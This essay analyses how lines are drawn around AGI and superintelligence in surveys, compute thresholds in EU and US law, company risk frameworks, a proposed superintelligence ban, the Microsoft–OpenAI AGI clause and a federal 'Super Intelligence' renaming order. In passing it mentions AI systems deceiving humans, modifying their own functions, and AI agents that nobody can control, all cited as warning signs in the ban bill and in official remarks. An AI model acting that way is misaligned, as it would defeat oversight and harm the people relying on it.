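But narrow questions leave out information that people want from a forecast of AGI. A government planning its pension system needs to know how much work machines will do in total, and a forecast about eight-hour software tasks is little help in predicting that for nursing or law. Adding a question for each occupation doesn't fully solve this. Suppose forecasters give each of ten abilities a 50% chance by 2035. The chance of having all ten by then could be 50%, if they all depend on the same breakthrough, or about one in a thousand, if they are independent. Readers can't tell which from a list of separate dates, so someone still has to ask about the combination, and that question will look a lot like a definition of AGI.

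Narrow questions also go out of date, as the SAT condition did. AI Impacts can compare answers about high-level machine intelligence from 2016 and 2024 because "every task" has not gone out of date. A question about the best benchmark in 2016 would probably have been useless by 2024. Forecasters can also write narrow questions only about abilities they have thought of, whereas a broad question also covers abilities they haven't.

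Surveys should therefore keep the broad questions, but a forecast of "AGI" should come with its full definition and a few narrower forecasts from the same people. AI Impacts could also ask some respondents about both tasks and occupations, show them their two dates, and let them explain or revise the difference. Those who kept a gap of fifty years would have to name an occupation they think would remain after machines can do every task.

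## Why do laws and safety rules draw lines on a continuous scale?

Capabilities rise gradually, as Epoch's index shows, but many decisions about them have only two outcomes, so somebody has to choose the capability level at which the decision changes. An official deciding whether a company may release a model has to either allow the release or refuse it, whereas a forecaster can publish two dates for AGI, each with its own definition, and let readers choose the one they need.

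Some rules can work without a line. A government could tax computing power by the unit, or send more inspectors to a laboratory as its models improve. Other rules need a line because they govern yes-or-no decisions. A court must find a company director guilty or not guilty, and a developer must decide whether to let the public download a model, knowing that it can't take back even part of the model afterward.

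### The cost of each mistake

The official can make two mistakes. If she restricts a harmless system, that is a false alarm, and it costs C₁ in lost sales, research and convenience. If she allows a dangerous system, that is a miss, and it costs C₂ in damage. Let p be the probability, given her evidence, that the system is dangerous. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C₁, and allowing it has an expected cost of pC₂. She should restrict it when

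(1 − p)C₁ < pC₂

which rearranges to

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

Suppose a regulator must either allow or restrict a system. Restricting a safe system does 1 unit of harm, and allowing a dangerous one does 9. She should draw the line at a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance that the system is dangerous. If the chance is 5%, restricting the system does 0.95 units of harm on average and allowing it does 0.45, so she should allow it. If the chance is 20%, the averages are 0.8 and 1.8, so she should restrict it.

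A system doesn't change when its chance of being dangerous reaches 10%. The boundary is there because of the costs of the two possible mistakes, so unlike Soter's boundary for planets, it doesn't need a gap in the scale. It also isn't arbitrary, because moving it would lead to worse decisions. An official who waited until 50% would allow a system with a 30% chance of being dangerous, at an expected cost of 2.7, when restricting it would have an expected cost of only 0.7.

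Mistakes about systems close to the line also do little harm. At 11%, the expected loss is 0.89 from restriction and 0.99 from permission, so the wrong choice adds only 0.10. A model just above a threshold hardly differs from one just below it, as people often complain, but society loses little by treating the two differently. The company that owns the restricted model may still lose a great deal.

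Under the formula, different duties also need different lines. Filling in a form is a small burden on a harmless developer, so a small probability of danger can justify it, while closing a laboratory needs much stronger evidence. But a form also prevents less harm than a closure. If a measure prevents only a fraction f of the damage, the line rises to C₁/(C₁ + fC₂). With C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 9, a safeguard that works half the time is worth imposing only when the probability of danger is above about 18%.

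The numbers are hard to estimate because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to derive p, and people disagree enormously about C₂. If a miss would do a million times as much harm as a false alarm, the official should restrict any system with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, which might mean nearly all of them. Opponents would reply that restriction also does great harm, such as leaving diseases uncured. Two officials can therefore agree on every test result and on what "dangerous" means, and still draw the line in different places.

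### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can't simply tell people to stop at 10%, because everyone would estimate the probability differently. They can instead set a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, or a standard, such as a duty to drive safely for the conditions. The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers must decide its content before anyone acts. A standard takes more work to apply, because drivers, police officers and judges must decide what it means in each case.

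The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends partly on how often it will be applied. Suppose a rule costs $10 million more to write than a standard but saves $1 million in lawyers and hearings each time someone applies it. The rule breaks even after ten cases. Only a few companies train the largest AI models, which favours a standard. But a developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training wants to know beforehand whether the resulting model will be legal, and under a standard it can't be sure until a regulator or court decides.

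Rules are predictable, but they misclassify some cases. A speed limit can prohibit a careful driver from doing 75 on an empty road yet allow a reckless one to do 65 in fog. Definitions of AGI involve the same choice between rules and standards. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter reads like a standard, while the Metaculus checklists are closer to rules. The limit of ten SAT exams in one of those checklists shows how a rule can become outdated when circumstances change.

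### Counting operations

The European Union's 2024 AI Act combines rules with standards. It defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The requirement to infer excludes programs that only follow instructions people wrote. The definition doesn't require any level of intelligence, so a spam filter that learned from examples can qualify as easily as Astra.

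The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is more demanding. Such a model must show "significant generality" and be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that attach a number to this standard. A model will usually count if its training took more than 10^23 operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training exceeds that threshold.

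The EU AI Act applies heavier duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Some American states have set a higher compute threshold and added a test of the developer's size.

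| Line | What puts a model or developer over it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Significant generality; 10^23 operations as a guide | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| California's SB 53, frontier developer | A model above 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model, and incident reports |
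| California's SB 53, large frontier developer | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework that the company must follow |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the amended version uses revenue instead, as California's law does.

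Revenue is a poor indicator of whether a model is dangerous. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train the world's most capable model and escape the duties on large developers, although California would still require the lighter reports. The revenue test makes more sense as an estimate of C₁, because the same paperwork burdens a small company more than a large one. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to require it only from companies that can easily afford it.

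Operations, by contrast, are supposed to tell a regulator something about p. Developers can also estimate them before training begins, which isn't true of any test score. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments that the model reads in training. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which puts it just over the European line.

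### Just under the line

If the same developer stops at 15 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10^24 operations and the presumption does not apply. The two models would probably be hard to tell apart. In France, many labour regulations begin at 50 employees, and economists have found that an unusual number of firms have 49. A developer close to a limit on operations has a similar reason to stop training early.

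The more serious worry is that a dangerous model could fall far below the limit, because training compute leaves out much of what determines a system's abilities. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness than in another, with the same training compute. A developer can also improve a small model by training it on a large model's answers, or improve any model by letting it reason for longer before it replies. Models of proteins and genes can be useful to a weapons maker at a fraction of the size of a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed this by setting a reporting line at 10^26 operations for most models but at 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

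Training compute becomes an even weaker proxy for ability over time. In 2024, Epoch researchers estimated that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need only an eighth as many two years later, or 1.25 × 10^25, and would fall below the American line. Richer developers also keep increasing the size of their training runs, so models that are no longer remarkable pass the European line. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and by June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models while missing dangerous ones.

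*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) accepts that compute is a crude proxy but defends it as a first filter: regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, then test those models to decide what safeguards they need. The two positions are partly compatible, because a crude proxy can still work as a filter. The filter must be easy to apply and rarely miss a dangerous model, but it can raise many false alarms if the closer examination takes little effort. The defence fails where compute alone triggers expensive requirements, or where dangerous models routinely fall below the threshold.

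European lawmakers included several ways to correct the threshold's errors. A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations can present evidence to rebut the presumption that it poses systemic risks. This reduces false alarms but doesn't catch risky models below the threshold, since companies have little reason to volunteer them. The Commission can therefore designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its test results and number of users. It can also change the threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year.

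These powers remove some of the predictability that made a number attractive. A developer planning a two-year project can't be sure that 10^25 will still be the line when the project ends, and a regulator who can lower the threshold when models become more dangerous can also raise it when companies complain. Losing some predictability still seems better than keeping a fixed number that loses most of its meaning within a few years.

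### Levels that companies set for themselves

Developers also draw lines based on what their models can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development because they could do damage before any customer uses them.

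In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level and limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities.

Those two statements imply different values of p. The first means only that the chance isn't negligible, while the second means that OpenAI accepts the model as Critical. An official whose threshold is 10% might restrict a model based on the first statement alone. But nobody can completely rule out anything, so saying that a risk can't be ruled out is useful only if the company also indicates how much doubt is too much. Otherwise, a cautious company will restrict a model on very little evidence, and a careless one will find the same evidence reassuring.

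Engineers can measure how many flaws a model finds in a set of programs and how many simulated attacks it completes. But they have to judge whether those programs resemble a power company's systems, how many systems count as "many", and whether a determined attacker would get more out of the model than the testers did. Even a perfect score leaves these questions open, because performance on a test can differ from the ability the test is supposed to measure.

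Anthropic's lines for chemical and biological weapons depend even more on judgement. CB-1 covers models that can help people make known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 covers models that can help them make novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 line. Both can be true because a model may save a skilled team months of work on a known pathogen without helping it invent a new one. Testing directly for CB-2 would mean having people make a novel weapon, which would be unethical. Anthropic therefore has to infer the answer from safer tasks, and two careful experts could disagree about the same results.

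Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. The trial couldn't establish whether a better plan on paper would lead to a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for stricter safeguards, but it applied them anyway because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had.

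A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does. It also gives the company more discretion, because the company defines the threshold, runs and interprets the tests, and earns money if the model goes on sale. Aguilera Briones recorded who profits from each verdict on AGI, and the same question applies here. California's law adds an outside check by requiring large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state therefore uses a crude number to decide which companies must write more careful standards of their own.

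### A ban on superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would put a category label into criminal law. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

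The bill uses a rule for a temporary measure and a standard for a permanent one. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the temporary measure is a pause on work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

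The European Union uses the same threshold of 10^25 operations, but a European developer who crosses it has to notify the Commission and test the model, while an American one would have to stop work. If both governments consider missing a dangerous model equally harmful, the American rule would need stronger evidence of danger, because a false alarm would do much more harm there. Crossing the threshold is weak evidence, since GPT-4 did so in 2023. The bill would pause work on any new model that took half as much computing as GPT-4, though Casar is right that it wouldn't pause all AI systems.

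The sponsors could answer that they consider a miss far more harmful, and some of their supporters also think a miss is likely. The Los Angeles Times quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, as saying that the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. If p is above 50%, restriction is the better choice whenever a miss is at least as harmful as a false alarm, however large the difference. Most of the disagreement about the pause is therefore about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a better definition would do little to resolve it.

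The definition matters a lot for the permanent ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, before its text was public. Sanders and Casar's summary for that announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The wording had changed by the day the bill was introduced. The sponsors' press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

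The earlier wording would have covered systems that most people wouldn't call superintelligent. A system that matched people across a broad range of tasks would be AGI, or perhaps less. Someone could have argued that Astra already qualified under that wording. The later wording is narrower because it requires a system to do better than people, and to do so in most domains.

The ban still doesn't specify which humans are the benchmark. If "human cognitive performance" means that of a median adult, the ban would begin close to the "Competent AGI" level of Morris and colleagues. If it means that of the best human in each domain, the ban would begin near their level for superintelligence, and if it means that of all humanity working together, the ban would begin even later. A company whose system fell between these thresholds could go years without knowing whether its product was illegal.

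Whether a model beats people in "most domains" depends on how someone counts the domains. A model might beat people in mathematics, programming, law, history and chemistry, but not in long-term memory, vision, planning or social understanding. It then wins five of nine domains, which is most of them. If a judge groups the five academic subjects into one domain, it wins only one of five. Stan describes the test as covering "most domains or tasks", and counting tasks would give another answer, because someone can always divide programming into a thousand tasks.

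The September summary covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities, a useful phrase that the later press release leaves out. This would stop a developer from selling a model in a weak harness and leaving customers to find a better one. But a prosecutor and a company would have to agree on what counts as easy, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that changing a few settings can make an enormous difference.

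Under the bill, a system also qualifies as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This criterion is closer to what the sponsors fear, and it requires no comparison with human performance. A system could meet it while being bad at most things people do, so "superintelligence" would partly mean "dangerous". Nobody can test for this ability directly, so an inspector would have to infer it from lesser abilities, which the bill lists. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls them "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

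Some of these would be poor boundaries if read literally. Any chatbot that can write a convincing liar into a story has some capacity to deceive, even if it never deceives its users. Accounts of the bill also differ on the consequences. Roll Call reports a ban on systems that display these characteristics, while Stan says the summary lists self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A ban needs to be much more exact than a warning sign, which can reasonably be vague because it only leads to a closer look.

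The penalties make this exactness more important. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies, could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the law. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a manager could be guilty without being certain that a model was superintelligent. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and Landes says the bill still needs a legally defensible definition.

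The new department could supply much of the missing detail. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A company would then learn from an official how the law applied to its system, before a jury had to decide. Many standards become workable this way, as an agency gradually turns them into rules. The process would also give the department, rather than Congress, most of the power to decide what superintelligence is.

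Another Senate bill defines superintelligence differently. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The bill would set up a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for anyone who deploys an advanced system without complying, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The programme would also assess artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly by whether a system can operate on its own for long periods. A machine that outperformed every living scientist but waited for a new question after each answer would be superintelligent under the Sanders–Casar definition, but probably not under the Hawley–Blumenthal one.

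## What happens when a contract or a government depends on a label?

Congress has not passed either bill, so no company has lost anything because its system met a definition of superintelligence. Microsoft came closer to such a loss, because for almost seven years it could have lost valuable rights under an agreement with OpenAI if OpenAI built AGI. The companies dropped that condition in April 2026. Five months later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", regardless of its capabilities. Calling a system AGI or "Super Intelligence" could not change what it was able to do, so any consequences had to come from how people responded to the label.

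### The AGI clause

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the agreement through OpenAI's public statements. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. The agreement used the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work. In 2023, OpenAI wrote on its website that its board would decide when the company had built AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover it.

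OpenAI could therefore raise money for computers without promising AGI to a single company, a promise that would have fit poorly with its mission of benefiting everyone. Microsoft got the early products but risked OpenAI's board one day denying it access to the best one. The charter's loose definition of AGI would have given the board a lot of discretion over that decision.

A 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI contained a much more exact test. Willison recounts a December 2024 report in The Information that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to press reports in 2025, Microsoft also had to agree that OpenAI had met this test.

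The profit test makes sense as protection for an investor. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, so Microsoft would keep its access at least until the technology could earn enough to pay them what they were owed. The test makes much less sense as a measure of intelligence. A model that found a cure for malaria might fail it if OpenAI gave the cure away, while a mediocre model with a monopoly on online advertising might pass. A price war with Google could delay the date when the test was met without making any model worse. The word "able" also left room for argument, because the companies would have to agree on a forecast of profits rather than check a figure in the accounts.

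In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and other companies' software could connect to OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

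A panel is less likely than OpenAI's board to reach the decision that suits OpenAI. But the panel still needs a definition of AGI, and the companies did not publish theirs. In February 2026, they said only that it had not changed. Microsoft also had less to lose from a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI, because the October deal gave it a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI.

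| Period | Who decided | Test | What a finding of AGI would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| From July 2019 | OpenAI's board | The charter's definition | Put the AGI system outside Microsoft's licence |
| 2023 agreement | OpenAI, reportedly with Microsoft's consent | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Ended Microsoft's rights to new technology |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | An unpublished definition | Ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
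| From 27 April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

### Why fixed dates replaced the label

OpenAI (2026) announced the last of these changes in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products on any company's cloud. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both read that phrase as ending the clause.

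OpenAI gave certainty and predictability as its reasons. Companies usually describe their deals in such terms, but here the explanation is plausible, because the old clause made the value of the contract depend on a forecast that the two sides had reason to make differently. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $1 billion at the end of each of the next five years but stops paying once a panel verifies AGI. If the chance of that happening is h in each year, as long as it hasn't happened yet, the expected total in billions of dollars is

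(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + (1 − h)⁴ + (1 − h)⁵

If OpenAI's managers put h at 20%, they expect to pay about $2.7 billion. If Microsoft's managers put it at 5%, they expect to receive about $4.3 billion. Both sides think the clause favors them, so it is easy to sign but harder to remove. OpenAI won't want to replace it with a fixed payment of more than $2.7 billion, and Microsoft won't want to accept less than $4.3 billion. They can still agree if their forecasts move closer together, if certainty is worth at least $1.6 billion to them combined, or if they trade something else at the same time. The April agreement included other trades, with OpenAI gaining the freedom to use other clouds and Microsoft ceasing to pay its own share.

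The clause also gave each company a reason to fight over the verdict. OpenAI would save money if the panel verified AGI early, while Microsoft would gain from each month of delay. It is much harder to dispute whether a given year, such as 2031, has arrived.

But the date stays fixed whatever OpenAI builds. If OpenAI builds an extraordinary system in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it, whether or not people call it AGI. OpenAI originally excluded AGI from the licence so that no single company would have a claim on it. The new contract is easier to plan around, but it no longer includes that protection.

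When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that September, he could tell a reporter that the term no longer triggered anything in the Microsoft contract. A year earlier, lawyers for both companies would have had to ask whether such a remark was a declaration. If the clause had still been in force and OpenAI had made a formal declaration, the panel would have faced the dispute over Astra with a great deal of money at stake. Brockman may have spoken more freely because the term no longer had contractual consequences, but Astra was also more capable than its predecessors, so this one remark can't show which change explains his wording.

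### When a label has effects of its own

Announcing a label for a system can change what happens to it even when the label adds no information, as when the imaginary panel awarded a $1 million prize. The successive versions of the AGI clause help show when this happens.

Someone must have the authority to apply the label. Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived would not have affected Microsoft's rights under any version of the clause, even if he was right, because the contract gave him no role in the decision.

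For a label to have consequences, a rule or an expectation must also be attached to it. If the same experts met again today and unanimously declared AGI under the same definition, OpenAI would still owe Microsoft its share of revenue through 2030. An expectation can be enough without a legal rule. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. The rival probably couldn't enforce this in court, but if investors and employees expected OpenAI to keep its word, calling a rival's project "close to AGI" could affect where they invested or worked.

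The third condition is that the label's effects are hard to reverse, since otherwise the label would matter only until it was withdrawn. Suppose the panel had verified AGI and then withdrawn its verdict a month later. Microsoft could have recovered its missing payments, but not necessarily the customers who had moved to another cloud, and it could not have recovered a month of research that OpenAI had withheld.

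Some labels are harder to reverse than others, but a label has no contractual or legal effect if nobody is entitled to apply it or if no contract or government decision depends on it. The total damage from a mistaken label is roughly the damage it does each day multiplied by the number of days it stands, plus any damage that nobody can repair afterwards.

### An order to say "Super Intelligence"

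On 19 September 2026, Trump asked his social media followers to choose a new name for AI from Superior, Extreme and Supreme Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. Three days later, at the United Nations, he announced "Super Intelligence", which hadn't been one of the options. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he complained "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

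Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. Federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that aren't statutes, as far as the law permits. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies don't have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents.

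The order justifies the new name by what the most advanced systems can do, but it applies the name to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a law firm's note, summarizes that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. A program that recommends films meets this definition. The order therefore gives weak and strong systems the same name, and someone who hears that a federal office uses "Super Intelligence" learns no more about its software than if the office had said "artificial intelligence".

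Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), another law firm's analysis, concludes that the order changes very little for most companies in the immediate future. The order amends no statute, places no duties on private parties and contains no penalty. The firm still advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals and filings because of the sentence about not acknowledging the old terms. It also advises them to use the original terms when they cite existing laws and contracts, so a supplier may have to use both names for the same product in one document.

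On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. Arnold & Porter think the accord could gain some legal force, because regulators can sometimes act against companies that break public promises, and courts may come to treat common practice as the standard of reasonable care. But the accord calls for these measures at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". If legal duties do grow out of it, the definition of "frontier model" will matter much more to companies than the definition of "super intelligence".

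### Who adopted the new name?

Trump has authority over the executive branch, and most agencies followed the order, though unevenly. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) relays examples from early November. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres, and the National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms. But the Pentagon used the old term to announce a project a day after the order, and recent press releases from the health department showed no change. IBTimes UK reports that when the Food and Drug Administration adopted the new term on 16 November, it explained that the order put no new obligations on people who submit information to it.

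Outside the executive branch, Trump could only press people to use the new term. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he named no penalty. Some people in business went along with him. Elon Musk corrected himself mid-sentence at a White House event, and his company SpaceXAI became SpaceXSI. But only one in 12 of Republican politicians' online posts about AI used the new term after the order, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in the Daily Beast's *Trump’s Bizarre Renaming Crusade Hits Humiliating Snag*. By contrast, almost all of Trump's allies had adopted "Gulf of America" when he renamed the Gulf of Mexico.

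Because of the order, a listener who hears a senator say "SI" may learn something about the senator's relations with the White House, though nothing about any machine. Newsroom America mentions concerns that the name had become a test of political loyalty. If so, it was a weak test in Congress, because many politicians failed it.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded on 30 September with his own order, which is reproduced in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*. State agencies under his authority must keep using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI", whatever the federal government calls the technology, unless the law requires otherwise. Newsom also argues in the order that a new name can't distract a person "of normal intelligence" from a failure to deal with the risks.

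A developer in San Francisco might now describe the same model as SI in a bid for a federal contract and as AI in the safety framework that California requires. This is a nuisance, but it doesn't change the model or the developer's duties. According to Mondaq, a more serious problem could arise if federal and state law came to use different definitions as well as different names, because the same product could then fall under one government's rules but not the other's.

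### Could the SEC make the word compulsory?

On 28 November Trump complained that Shannon Bream, a Fox News anchor, kept saying "artificial intelligence". He said Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. Trump did not say whom the requirement would cover. The SEC, a financial regulator, has power over what publicly traded companies tell investors, but it could hardly dictate how a news anchor speaks. It had announced no formal change by the following day, according to a Washington Post report that IBTimes UK cites.

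*Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes several ways the commission could try to get companies to use the term. It could define "super intelligence" and tell companies that using a similar term might mislead investors. Its staff could issue guidance and question companies that kept using the old name. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

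In early December, *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), on the Russian news site 72news.ru, relayed an article from The Atlantic in which lawyers doubted that the SEC had the authority to require the term "superintelligence". They pointed to a 2015 appeals court decision that the commission could not force companies to use particular wording. This is probably the "conflict minerals" case, in which the court struck down a requirement that some companies describe their products as not found to be "conflict free". William Birdthistle, a former director at the SEC, thought that all the agency's tools together would not secure compliance.

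A mandate would also fit badly with the SEC's job of protecting investors from misleading statements. In 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. If a retailer had to tell shareholders that "super intelligence" sets its prices, those who knew the term's older meaning might think the retailer owned something far more powerful than ordinary forecasting software. They could look up the government's definition, but the rule itself would have caused their confusion.

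### The draft definition

The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the capabilities of today's frontier systems. His proposal has to assess whether the new definition should change or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence, and which other laws Congress would then need to amend. This part of the order could affect companies the most, but it attracted far less attention than Trump's posts.

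The deadline was 28 November, the day Trump complained about Bream. No news outlet seems to have reported a draft by then, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the proposal goes to the president and, as Arnold & Porter note, the order doesn't specify whether it will be published.

A new definition would matter because agencies have built contract terms, reporting duties and grant programmes on the existing one. Suppose an agency requires its suppliers to test any "artificial intelligence" for errors before delivery, and one supplier sells it a simple program that ranks job applications. The program makes recommendations, so the supplier has to test it. If Congress replaced the definition with one that covered only systems with abilities like Astra's, the requirement might no longer apply to the program, even though it would still make the same mistakes about applicants. A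 broader definition could extend the requirement to software that nobody now has to test.

A change to the definition by Congress would meet all the conditions for a label to have effects, because Congress has the authority to make it, existing rules already depend on the definition, and only another act of Congress could change it back. The renaming meets these conditions much less fully. It affects the documents and careers of people who work for the president, but no rule applies differently to a system because an agency calls it SI. A later president could also reverse the order with a signature. The government would then have to pay for new websites and signs, a small cost compared with that of reversing a finding of AGI under the Microsoft contract.

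### One dialogue with two names

When Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September, their governments agreed to hold talks about the risks and benefits of AI. The American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the new term. But the following Monday, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

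American officials kept to their own version. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a dialogue "on SI" that would include a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. The Russian state outlet Sputnik used "AI" in the headline of its report, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The two names probably cause little trouble while both governments have the same events in mind. Bessent has mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside governments, and officials can discuss either without deciding what to call the technology. The names could cause trouble if an agreement used one of them to define a duty. Suppose each side promised to report "incidents involving superintelligence". If a group of ordinary AI agents broke into a power company, American officials would expect a report, since their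 government calls all AI by that name. Chinese officials who gave the word its older meaning could reply that no superintelligence was involved. Listing the kinds of incident to report would avoid that argument, and neither side would have to give up its preferred name.

### Banning what the government says it uses

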